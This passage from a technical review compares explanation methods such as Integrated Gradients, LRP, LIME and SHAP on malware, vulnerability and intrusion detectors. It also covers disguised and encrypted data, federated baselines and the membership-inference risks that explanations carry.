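| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |

Integrated Gradients has the best average, with LRP close behind. On Android and PDF features, the three white-box methods score almost the same. The methods differ most on bytecode, where deleting the instructions chosen by Integrated Gradients or LRP strongly affected the prediction and deleting those chosen by the other methods had little effect. On source code, LIME is ahead of Integrated Gradients by 0.003, and plain gradients are nearly as bad as SHAP. The ranking therefore changes with the kind of data, even within a single study that used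 the same test throughout.

Sparsity measures how few features an explanation asks the analyst to read. The researchers scaled each explanation's attributions to run from −1 to 1, drew their histogram $h$, and computed the share that lies within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r)=\int_{-r}^{r}h(t)\,dt$$

The area under this curve is close to 1 when a few features carry nearly all the weight. On bytecode, Integrated Gradients scored 0.999 and LEMNA 0.625. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled attribution above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a value that high. This is probably because LEMNA's fused lasso pushes neighbouring instructions towards equal importance. A method needs to do well on both criteria, because it can pass a deletion test while marking everything as relevant, or produce a short list of features that do not matter.

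LIME and Integrated Gradients can explain the same code very differently. One snippet reserves room for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it with a function called memmove. LIME highlights memmove. Integrated Gradients highlights wmemset, an earlier call that fills the text to be copied with letters, and LIME counts that call as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would prefer LIME's answer because memmove causes the overflow. But that answer isn't necessarily more faithful to the network, which may have learned to react to wmemset. Over all the snippets, the two methods did equally well in the deletion test.

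### Empty explanations and unrepeatable ones

Warnecke and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that a method can produce a usable explanation for every input. This is different from the summing property of the same name. Black-box methods may be incomplete because they learn from altered copies of the input, and if every copy is classified the same way as the original, the regression has almost nothing to fit. The researchers found that a method could sometimes produce a usable explanation if at least 5% of the copies fell in the other class, and they counted how many inputs met that threshold.

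Black-box methods could reliably explain only 31% of benign Android apps, compared with 97.1% of malicious ones. (The paper's appendix gives 24.2% and 32.6% for what appears to be the same quantity.) A few suspicious features make an app malicious, so deleting features at random often makes a malicious app look benign but hardly ever does the reverse. More than 65% of all the apps therefore had no reliable black-box explanation, compared with 44.9% for bytecode, 14.2% for PDFs and 7.1% for source code. For one app classified as benign, SHAP returned a list of zeros. This gap is serious in practice because after a missed attack, an investigator needs to know why the detector judged the file harmless.

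Stability was the next weakness. The researchers explained each input three times and measured the overlap between the lists of top features:

$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of top features from run $i$, and $k$ is 10, or 50 for bytecode.

| Method | Android features | PDF features | Source code | Bytecode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.040 |
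| LEMNA | 0.421 | 0.304 | 0.416 | 0.016 |
| SHAP | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.007 |
| White-box methods | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every black-box method replaced more than half of its top features from one run to the next. On bytecode, two LIME runs shared about two instructions out of 50, and two SHAP runs usually shared none. The PDF overlaps are better than they look, because two random picks of 10 from 135 features would overlap by only 0.07 on average. The white-box methods scored perfectly because their calculations have no random step.

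The black-box methods were unstable partly because each explanation used only 500 altered copies. A regression on those 500 observations had to estimate thousands of coefficients for Android features and hundreds of thousands for long bytecode files. The original LIME experiments used several thousand copies. Using more copies would probably have made the lists steadier, but each explanation would have taken longer.

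LEMNA took about 690 seconds on average to explain a bytecode sample, compared with 4.5 seconds for SHAP, 0.74 for LIME, 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.013 for LRP. For the largest app, which had 530,000 features, LEMNA took about an hour. These times exclude making and scoring the altered copies, so the black-box methods actually take longer.

The last criterion, robustness, is whether an attacker can make an explanation stop matching the verdict it is supposed to explain. Warnecke and colleagues reviewed published attacks rather than running their own, and gave all six methods the lowest rating. They noted, however, that most of these attacks targeted images and would often break a program if applied directly to its code.

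### LEMNA's original claims

Guo and colleagues reported "much higher fidelity" for LEMNA than for existing methods. In Warnecke and colleagues' study, LIME beat LEMNA in the deletion test on all four detectors, including a PDF classifier like the one Guo and colleagues used, but LEMNA beat SHAP on three of the four.

Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three linear formulas and a fused-lasso limit of 0.001 for sequences, ten times looser than the limit Guo and colleagues used on program code. The main error figures in the LEMNA paper came from a different kind of test, but that cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because LEMNA also beat LIME in Guo and colleagues' deletion test. Warnecke and colleagues did not test the detection of function starts, where LEMNA's advantage was largest. LEMNA may still be a good choice for that task, but its general advantage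 over LIME did not appear in the independent implementation.

For a team that cannot see inside a detector, Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME or model stealing. In model stealing, the team queries the detector many times, trains its own network on the answers, and applies a white-box method such as LRP to that copy. In tests with copies of one, two and three layers, LRP's top ten features for a copy overlapped with its top ten for the original by about 70% on Android features and 55% on PDF features. Model stealing therefore gives an investigator a partly correct list where LIME and SHAP might return an empty one, but it requires unlimited queries, and the investigator cannot tell which of the ten features belong only to the copy.

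### What a deletion test measures

All of these accuracy results depend on deleting features, which can leave a record that could never occur, as LIME's altered copies can. If a test removes an app's permission to use the internet but leaves its calls to a web browser, the resulting app does not work, and the detector saw nothing like it in training. Similarly, an all-zero vector does not correspond to any token of C. If the score drops after such a deletion, the detector may be reacting to the unusual input rather than to the loss of evidence. Comparing methods at the same $k$ helps a little, because every method deletes the same number of features, but a method can still gain by picking the features whose removal is most disruptive.

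The replacement value also matters. Suppose a detector's score is $0.5x_1+0.4x_2$, and both features equal 1 in the record being explained. Across ordinary traffic, $x_1$ averages 0.9 and $x_2$ averages 0.1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. With the average record as the baseline, the attributions are 0.05 and 0.36, so it ranks $x_2$ first.

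| Ranking | Score drop if the top feature becomes 0 | Score drop if it becomes its average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline ($x_1$ first) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average baseline ($x_2$ first) | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Each version scores best on the test that uses the same baseline. In Warnecke and colleagues' study, LIME and SHAP also made their altered copies by setting features to zero, so the zero baseline did not favour Integrated Gradients alone. When a study gives its methods different baselines, the test's baseline can determine which method scores best.

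Two further problems are specific to yes-or-no features. First, a detector may classify a file as benign because it lacks something, such as JavaScript, but setting an absent feature to zero changes nothing, so an explanation can never score better for naming it. Second, features can be redundant. If either of two JavaScript counters is enough to trigger a detector, deleting one leaves the score unchanged. That counter then looks irrelevant at the first step of the curve, and the dependence appears only when both are deleted.

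Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. Guo and colleagues supplemented their deletion test with tests that keep or transplant the selected features. Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids giving it incomplete records, but it measures something else, as the intrusion studies below show. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) avoids deletion. It compares SHAP's top features with a list of indicators that security knowledge links to each attack, for three detectors trained on a balanced subset of the intrusion dataset CICIDS2017. Precision is the share of top features that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the top features cover. If an attack has four indicators and three of them appear among the top five features, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and their harmonic mean is 0.67. One weakness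 is that a faithful explanation would score poorly if the detector itself relied on the wrong features.

The objection weakens Warnecke and colleagues' ranking most where the gaps between methods are small. The differences between Integrated Gradients and LRP are too small to mean much. The difference on bytecode is much harder to dismiss, because an instruction that does nothing is still legitimate, and the black-box methods' lists there changed almost completely from run to run.

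### Logs, PDFs and images in one study

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared eight explanation methods on three kinds of data in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*. They scored the methods on eight measures and also showed the results to security experts. SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper, and this one is separate from the SoK by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues.

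The log data came from a cluster of 200 rented servers running Hadoop, a system for processing large files. It holds 11.2 million entries, built from 29 types of event, and 2.9% of them are anomalous. A recurrent network that read ten events at a time and predicted the next reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.32%. For one anomalous sequence, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT all put the most weight on the first event, which records the routine arrival of a data block. Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and measures the change, put the most weight on a message that a process was shutting down. Five of the ten events reported exceptions, but neither group of methods ranked any of them first. An expert the researchers interviewed rejected the block's arrival as a leading cause.

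The PDF test used the same 135 features as Mimicus+ and a similar network, with an accuracy of 99.6%. The published top-ten lists allow a direct comparison:

- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT chose the same ten features in the same order.
- SHAP shared six of those ten.
- LIME, plain gradients and occlusion each shared one.

The list from Integrated Gradients starts with three measures of where images sit in the file and includes neither JavaScript counter. In Warnecke and colleagues' study, those two counters dominated the explanations for malicious PDFs, and Integrated Gradients ranked them among its top features. Two research groups applied the same method to the same features and directed analysts to different ones. The networks may have learned different rules from the same files, as can happen when features are correlated, or the groups may have used different baselines, but the published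 lists do not show which.

The third test concerned adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Bhusal and colleagues checked whether the spread of the attributions could reveal the alteration. With plain gradients, one measure of spread caught 93.64% of altered images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 99.38% precision. Another measure caught 93.50% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 99.63% precision. The same rule did not work for both datasets, because the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an attribution from the median, was larger for altered digits than for clean ones but smaller for altered photographs. With Integrated Gradients, the spread could not separate altered images from clean ones at all.

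Yet Integrated Gradients had the best faithfulness score of the eight methods, 0.777, and plain gradients had the worst, 0.105. So the method that describes a verdict most faithfully is not always the most useful for a security task. These scores are averages over the study's data, so we can't tell from them whether the best method differed between logs and PDFs.

Occlusion scored well on faithfulness, at 0.676, but the features it listed for PDFs were mainly creation dates, page counts and box sizes. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that numerical scores can reward bad explanations. The high score and strange list would also fit a correct explanation of a badly trained model. One of the listed features counts boxes in US letter format, and Warnecke and colleagues found that the same feature influenced their own PDF network. They considered it an accident of the dataset.

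### Network intrusion data

Studies of flow records can test whether a ranking of explanation methods holds even within one kind of data. *E-XAI* (Arreche, Guntur and Roberts, 2024) tested SHAP and LIME on three intrusion datasets with seven types of model, using versions of Warnecke and colleagues' six criteria. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) ran DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP on the same datasets with a neural network. The datasets are NSL-KDD (148,517 records, 41 features), CICIDS-2017 (about 2.8 million records, 78 features) and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 (about 31 million records, 29 features).

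Arreche and Abdallah tested accuracy by removing the top features during training as well as testing. This avoids giving a model inputs unlike its training data, but it measures how well a new model can do without those features, not whether the original model used them. On SIMARGL2021, removing the features that LRP and Integrated Gradients ranked highest cut accuracy from about 0.7 to 0.3. On CICIDS-2017, removing the top features from Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT cut it only from about 0.85 to 0.79, and removing LRP's left it unchanged or raised it. Arreche and Abdallah suggest that hidden relationships among the features compensate for the loss. The dataset's columns are consistent with this, since they include both "Packet Length Mean" and "Average Packet Size". A retrained model can use one of these if the other is missing, so the lack of a drop in accuracy does not prove that LRP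 misdescribed the original network.

A second test checked whether changing the top features could change a record's classification. The researchers took 100 records from each class, varied the two highest-ranked features across their range in steps of 0.1, and counted how many records changed class. The table shows the results averaged over the classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
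|---|---|---|---|
| SIMARGL2021 (3 classes) | 8% | 90% | 98% |
| CICIDS-2017 (7 classes) | 86% | 27% | 44% |
| NSL-KDD (5 classes) | 16% | 21% | 21% |

DeepLIFT is far behind on the first dataset and far ahead on the second, although both contain flow records and the same researchers ran the same test on each. No method does well on NSL-KDD. The test is rough, because the software for Integrated Gradients and LRP ran out of memory when more features were varied, and many of the altered records probably could not occur in real traffic. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a method that worked on one set of flows will work on another.

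Results from repeated runs were more mixed than in Warnecke and colleagues' study. The three methods returned the same list every time for a single record, but when they ranked features over many records, only 11 to 13 of the top 20 features on CICIDS-2017 appeared in all three runs. Arreche and Abdallah attribute this to chance differences within a collection of records. An analyst can therefore rely on getting the same explanation each time for one alert, but a monthly chart of "most important features" may change even if the detector has not.

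Arreche and Abdallah conclude that white-box methods are slightly better than SHAP and LIME on most criteria but less stable. On NSL-KDD, SHAP and LIME gave steadier rankings over many records than any white-box method, the opposite of what Warnecke and colleagues found for single inputs. On CICIDS-2017, SHAP with a support vector machine classifier had the best result in the accuracy test. But the comparison confounds methods with models, because SHAP and LIME explained seven types of model and the white-box methods only one. A steep accuracy drop for SHAP may mean only that the support vector machine depends on few features. The black-box tests also varied the top five features, while the white-box tests varied two. Arreche and Abdallah do not yet recommend any of their three methods for live use. Advice to prefer them would not apply to many companies anyway, because Integrated Gradients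 and LRP need a neural network, and tree ensembles are more common in industrial intrusion detection.

The explanation methods ranked differently again on the alert classifier from Tallinn, a recurrent network. In Kalakoti and colleagues' test, each trial replaced a random group of features with baseline values, and the score was the correlation between the group's total attribution and the change in the model's output. DeepLIFT scored highest, LIME scored 0.42, SHAP scored 0.40, and Integrated Gradients scored lowest, with an average of 0.18. Integrated Gradients' scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 over 2,000 alerts, so its attributions were a reasonable guide for some alerts but no guide for others.

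The same method name can refer to different implementations. Kalakoti and colleagues ran SHAP with DeepExplainer, which approximates Shapley values with an extended form of DeepLIFT. Arreche and Abdallah also used DeepExplainer but reported its results as DeepLIFT. In Kalakoti and colleagues' study, DeepExplainer scored 0.40 and a separate implementation of DeepLIFT scored 0.76, a gap larger than most of those between differently named methods. The reason is likely the reference data, since DeepExplainer averages over a set of background records and DeepLIFT usually uses only one.

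### Whether a ranking carries over

The next table shows where Integrated Gradients, the winner in Warnecke and colleagues' study, came in each faithfulness test.

| Data | Study | Test | Best method | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android features, PDFs, bytecode | Warnecke and colleagues | Deletion | Integrated Gradients | 1st of 6 |
| Source code | Warnecke and colleagues | Deletion | LIME | 2nd of 6 |
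| Logs, PDFs and images together | Bhusal and colleagues | Correlation | Integrated Gradients | 1st of 8 |
| Intrusion alerts | Kalakoti and colleagues | Correlation | DeepLIFT | Last of 4 |
| NSL-KDD flows | Arreche and Abdallah | Retraining | LRP | Behind LRP |
| CICIDS-2017 flows | Arreche and Abdallah | Retraining | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Joint 1st of 3 |
| SIMARGL2021 flows | Arreche and Abdallah | Retraining | Integrated Gradients, LRP | Joint 1st of 3 |

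No explanation method is best on every kind of security data. The safest general finding is that, on long inputs to a neural network, white-box methods, which use the network's internals, are more accurate, faster and repeatable. Methods that rely on randomly altered copies of a long input cover too little of it to be useful. On short inputs the white-box advantage shrinks, and LIME can match the best white-box method.

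The studies don't establish a best method for each data type, such as DeepLIFT for alerts. They differed in the test, baseline, software and network as well as the data, and any of these differences could have changed how the methods ranked. A security team gets better evidence by comparing two or three methods on its own detector, using a replacement value that represents normal activity in its own traffic.

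None of these benchmarks tested a transformer, so the rankings above are not direct evidence about newer transformer models of traffic or logs. Bhusal and colleagues expect transformers to be useful for security logs because they can relate events that are far apart, but advise care in explaining them. According to earlier work they cite, attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, are neither faithful nor stable as explanations.

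### What the explanations exposed in the datasets

Explanations may be more useful for checking a detector before its release than for explaining single alerts. Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security, which they call artefacts, by reviewing their explanations as an analyst would.

In the PDF data, the feature that counts JavaScript elements was present in 88% of malicious files and 6% of benign ones. JavaScript is a sensible clue, but this imbalance makes the task too easy. If the classes are the same size, flagging every file that contains JavaScript would be right about 91% of the time. An attacker who hides or avoids JavaScript could evade a detector that relies on this clue. Other influential features made less sense. The network associated a count of fonts with benign files, and the number of trailer sections, which are part of a PDF's internal bookkeeping, also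 influenced its output.

In the Android data, three features together pushed the verdict towards benign: a touchscreen, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet, although malicious apps often have all three. The features that pushed towards malicious were more convincing. For example, permission to send text messages matches a known fraud in which apps secretly message premium-rate numbers. For source code, the explanations highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which hints that the network had memorised quirks of its training examples. The explanations also led the researchers to notice that VulDeePecker cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove code that an expert would need to recognise the flaw.

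Warnecke and colleagues write that they found artefacts in all four systems, but they describe them for only three. Their account of the bytecode detector is favourable. In every GoldDream sample, LRP and Integrated Gradients highlighted the same instructions, which belong to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. This shows that the network found malicious code. But because all the samples contained the same sequence, the network may recognise one fixed fragment and miss a rewritten version.

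An explanation reveals an artefact only if the method is faithful and the reader knows enough to find the feature suspicious. Reading explanations one at a time is also slow. *AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool for auditing a whole model. Trustee takes a trained model and its training data and produces a decision tree that imitates the model, and a report on how far to trust it. The tree is a surrogate model for the entire detector, whereas LIME's formula covers only the area around one input. The tree's fidelity is how closely its answers match the model's.

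Jacobs and colleagues were looking for underspecification. This occurs when the training data fit many different rules equally well, so that a high test score does not show which rule the model learned. They applied Trustee to published models that others could fully reproduce and identified three forms of the problem:

- **Shortcut learning.** The model uses an easy clue that has nothing to do with the attack. For example, if every attack in a dataset came from one laboratory machine, a detector could learn to recognise the machine.
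- **Spurious correlation.** A feature goes with the attack in the training data but has no real link to it, such as a port number that the researchers happened to use.
- **Out-of-distribution weakness.** The model fails on records unlike those it trained on, for example because it learned a narrow range of packet sizes.

If a decision tree's first split uses one packet field and separates nearly all the attacks from the benign traffic, an engineer can see the shortcut without reading thousands of attributions. Kumar and Thing (2024) have since applied Trustee and SHAP to deep-learning intrusion detectors on two attack datasets.

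The tree matches the model only on the records used to build it. Two detectors that agree on all of those records would get the same tree, even if one uses the suspicious field and the other uses a field that always accompanies it. A tree that relies on one field therefore proves that the dataset allows a shortcut, but not that the model uses it. To find out, an engineer has to change that field in valid records, leave the attack intact, and check whether the model's classification changes.

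## Experiments on private, disguised and encrypted data

The benchmarks above used public datasets that researchers could gather in one place and whose columns they could mostly understand. Companies often can't provide their real traffic in that form. Privacy measures may disguise a column so thoroughly that even a faithful explanation is useless, or prevent access to the reference records that SHAP needs. Explanations can also reveal what was in the training data, which gives companies a reason to withhold them or make them less precise.

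### One flow record, before and after disguise

In a hypothetical example, a detector gives one of a company's flow records a score of 0.78, against a base value of 0.05. Before sharing its data, the company renames the columns, hashes ports into buckets, sorts byte counts and durations into numbered ranges, and replaces each address with a made-up one. In this example, a detector would learn the same rule from the original and the disguised data.

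| Original column | Value | Disguised column | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 4444 | C1 | 7 | +0.31 |
| Bytes sent | 48,200,310 | C2 | 9 | +0.28 |
| Duration | 611 seconds | C3 | 5 | +0.09 |
| Destination address | 198.51.100.23 | C4 | 203.0.113.88 | +0.05 |

The attributions are equally faithful in both versions. From the original columns, an analyst can see that a machine sent 48 megabytes to an outside server in ten minutes, through a port that ordinary services rarely use, and can start looking for stolen files. From "C1 = 7", the analyst can't work out what to investigate. Nadeem and colleagues found security studies that replace feature names with integers, which turns even a readable model, such as a decision tree, into a black box.

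How much the company can recover depends on the disguise. It can undo the renaming with a list of the old names. From a range, it can recover "between 10 and 100 million bytes", but not the exact count. Hashing loses more information, as with the library names in EMBER2024. If port 443, which carries ordinary encrypted web traffic, is also in bucket 7, the detector can't distinguish the two ports, and no explanation method can recover the difference.

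Principal component analysis (PCA), another common disguise, replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. For example, a component could be 0.6 times the packet count plus 0.8 times the duration, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the detector's score is half the component, a flow with a packet count of 2 and a duration of −1 has a component of 0.4, which gets an attribution of 0.2. Traced back to the original columns, that attribution is +0.6 for the packet count and −0.4 for the duration. The disguised explanation therefore shows one weak clue instead of two strong ones with opposite effects on the score.

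The holder of the original data can avoid most of these problems by treating the disguising step and the detector as one model and running the explanation method on the original columns, but an outside researcher or vendor who receives only the disguised file can't do this.

### Encrypted payloads

Encryption hides the content of network traffic from both analysts and models. In *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) studied what classifiers can still learn from traffic protected by TLS 1.3, the current standard for web encryption. They used two published models, ET-BERT and YaTC. ET-BERT is a transformer that reads packet bytes as a sequence of tokens, while YaTC arranges the bytes in a grid that keeps packets separate. In 348 experiments, they hid or scrambled part of the input, retrained the model, and measured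 how accurately it could tell ten websites or services apart, a task where guessing would score about 0.10.

| What the model received | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Everything, with random addresses and ports | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Encrypted payload only | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Payload with every byte set to the same value | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Payload with every byte set at random | 0.12 | 0.30 |

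YaTC did just as well on random bytes as on the real encrypted ones, and better when every byte had the same value. It could learn only length from the payload, and the encrypted bytes were noise that made the length harder to detect. ET-BERT learned almost nothing from the payload.

The paper that introduced *ET-BERT* (2022) attributed the model's accuracy to imperfect randomness in the ciphers, and noted that the model scored close to 100% on datasets that used weaker ciphers. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked three of those datasets and found that 89.3% to 98.9% of the sessions were not encrypted, so the patterns the model found were probably in plain text.

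If a heat map highlights particular bytes in a TLS 1.3 payload, an analyst shouldn't look for meaning in them, because the model may be responding to where the payload ends or may have memorised training examples. The model does rely on highlighted addresses, but they may only show where the researchers collected the traffic. The same is true of TCP sequence numbers and timestamps, which vary with the session and the time. Randomising all these fields cut ET-BERT's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.59 and YaTC's from 0.93 to 0.68 when each model used its original input format.

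These experiments tested website identification, not attack detection. The payload result should carry over to attack detection because it follows from how the encryption works. The size of the drop from hiding addresses should not carry over, since it differed greatly even between the study's two datasets. ET-BERT averaged about 0.70 on the older dataset and 0.33 on the newer one. Because the models were retrained, as in Arreche and Abdallah's tests, the results also don't show what any particular trained model used.

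Explanations of encrypted-traffic models list important packets or bytes but rarely show how the evidence fits together. To address this, *Traffic-CBM* (2026) builds named concepts into the classifier, so that an analyst can read those instead of byte positions.

### Baselines that nobody can share

SHAP needs a sample of real traffic as its reference records, and companies that want to build a detector together may be unable to pool their traffic. Federated learning still lets them train a shared detector. Each company trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them. However, the companies still have no common set of reference records for SHAP.

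*XAI FL-IDS* (Gholamrezazadeh and Montazerolghaem, 2026) builds a federated intrusion detector from Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of 157,800 records with 14 attacks on connected devices. In each round, ten simulated participants add a decision tree to the current model, and the server keeps only the best participant's version. Each participant computes SHAP values on its own test records, and the server computes them on a central test set. The detector's accuracy was above 99%.

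This shows that the calculation can run at both levels, but it is an easy test of whether participants' explanations agree. The researchers balanced the classes across the ten shares, whereas a bank and a factory would see different traffic and attacks. Real participants also couldn't give the server a central test set. An earlier system that they describe, FEDXAIIDS, applied SHAP to the combined model and ranked a feature marking UDP traffic as the most important. A single overall ranking doesn't show whether the feature matters to every participant. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026), another federated intrusion detector, acknowledges that feature importance in a combined model may not reflect an individual participant's data.

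Participants can disagree even when they run the same model. For example, the earlier linear detector, which adds 0.001 to its score per packet, could also add 0.01 per second and score a flow of 500 packets that lasts 60 seconds.

| Reference data | Average packets | Average duration | Packet attribution | Duration attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 50 s | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Company B | 450 | 10 s | 0.05 | 0.50 |
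| Both, equally weighted | 275 | 30 s | 0.225 | 0.30 |

Company A's analysts would correctly look at the packet count to see what is unusual on their network, and company B's would correctly look at the duration, so the pooled answer fits neither company well.

The pooled row is also the average of the two rows above it, and this is true of more than linear detectors. Marginal SHAP averages over reference records, so for any shared model

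$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{n}\,\phi_i^{(c)}(x)$$

where $\phi_i^{(c)}$ is the attribution computed with participant $c$'s reference records, $n_c$ is how many it used and $n$ is the total. Participants could therefore obtain the exact pooled explanation by exchanging attributions and never records. The catch is that every participant has to receive the flow being explained, which may itself be confidential.

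*Federated SHAP* instead builds a substitute baseline. For tabular data, the participants jointly run fuzzy c-means, a clustering method in which a record can belong partly to several groups, and use the cluster centres as reference data. Researchers have also tried this in a federated traffic classifier whose participants had different mixes of traffic, and reported accuracy comparable to that of central training.

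Substitutes like this need checking, because a model's output for an average record can be far from its average output. Suppose a detector gives 1 to any flow of more than 300 packets and 0 to the rest, and that nine of ten reference flows have 50 packets and one has 3,050. A flow of 500 packets gets an attribution of 0.9 against the real records, but 0 against their average of 350 packets. Two cluster centres, at 50 and 3,050, give 0.9 if they are weighted nine to one, but 0.5 if they are weighted equally. Cluster centres, like average records, can describe impossible traffic.

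Few studies measure how federated training affects explanations. *Exploring Explainability in Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns medical images, calls the subject "largely unexplored". In finance, *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) found that a federated fraud model and a centrally trained one shared the same ten most important features, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the three simulated banks held random shares of the same data, so this is close to a best case.

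When participants hold different columns about the same people, detailed explanations can reveal private values. With the linear detector above, a partner who knows the weight (0.001 per packet) and the average (100) can turn an attribution of 0.4 back into a count of 500. *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (Wang, 2019) proposed giving one party detailed attributions for its own columns and a single joint score for all of the other party's. This protects the individual values, but an analyst can't tell which of the partner's columns mattered.

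### What explanations reveal about training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A successful attack on a fraud detector could show that a person was a customer of a certain bank, and one on a malware detector could show a malware author that the vendor already has a copy of the file.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal which records a model was trained on. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records barely affect the output, and the gradients at those records are small and even. They therefore guessed that a record was in the training set if its attributions varied little. Half the records in each test were from the training set, so random guessing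 would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Better than guessing |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Better than guessing |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
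| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Adult (census records) | 14 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

Integrated Gradients and LRP leaked about as much information as plain gradients. Attacks on LIME did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence of safety because LIME was so slow that the researchers used models trained on only 1,000 records, and at that size the gradient attack on the Purchase dataset also failed. They also argue that LIME's apparent safety may be a flaw. If a model has memorised its training data, its explanations should reflect this, and LIME may miss it because it queries the model on unrealistic records.

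Explanations did not help an attacker who could already see the model's loss or its full list of class probabilities. A company that publishes detailed scores therefore gains little by hiding its attributions. Explanations that return influential training records are much more dangerous, because the researchers could use them to reconstruct nearly the whole training set when the data was high-dimensional. A security tool that justifies an alert by showing similar past incidents could likewise reveal one client's incident to another.

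In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) audited 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic-sign images. Their main measure is the share of members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Guessing would identify 0.1% of members. They report that Shokri and colleagues' type of attack identified 0.1% to 0.6%, and that it was right 59% to 62% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the original study had found such attacks ineffective. The *DeepLeak* attack identified far more members, and changing each explanation method's settings then reduced the leak.

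| Method | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, adjusted | Traffic signs, default | Traffic signs, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 28.83% | 0.29% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 21.52% | 0.13% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 43.52% | 15.88% |

The default figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers prepared the attack with non-members from a different distribution than the members. When both came from the same distribution, the rates on CIFAR-10 were only 0.07% to 0.52%. Some of the gain may come from telling two kinds of picture apart, which is easier than recognising a training record. It is also doubtful that the fix does so little harm to the explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never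 changed would get a perfect score, even though an analyst would learn nothing from it.

None of these attacks were tested on network flows, logs or malware. They worked because the models did much better on their training data than on new data, and attacks on security models should depend on the same gap. The number of features also seems to matter. In Shokri and colleagues' simulations, gradients were almost unrelated to membership below about 100 features, and the link appeared between 1,000 and 10,000. The flow datasets described earlier have 29 to 78 features and EMBER2024 has 2,568, so malware detectors look more exposed. But models with few features can also leak membership. Gul and Homayounvala's central fraud model had 40 features, and an attacker using its SHAP values inferred membership correctly 61.67% of the time. They had deliberately set the model up to memorise and gave the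 attacker true membership labels to learn from, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Simplified copies of a model can also reveal which records it was trained on. According to a review, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Naretto and colleagues found that membership attacks worked better on decision trees and surrogate models than on the black boxes. A tree like Trustee's, which is built from the detector's own training data, may therefore be riskier to share with a partner than the detector's verdicts.

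### What privacy noise does to an explanation

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record by adding random noise. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]$$

A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection and more noise. One person's record can make an outcome at most 3.3 times more likely when $\varepsilon$ is 1.2, but the limit is almost 3,000 times when $\varepsilon$ is 8.

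Gul and Homayounvala compared adding noise to the SHAP values with adding it to the fraud model, at a stated budget of 1.2. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, the model's quality as measured by the area under its precision-recall curve (chance is about 0.5 on this balanced data), and how closely the explanations matched the originals.

| Set-up | Attack accuracy | Model quality | Top-ten overlap | Rank correlation |
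|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no noise | 61.67% | 0.901 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Federated, no noise | 51.58% | 0.899 | 100% | 0.980 |
| Federated, noise on SHAP values | 49.75% | 0.899 | 80% | 0.793 |
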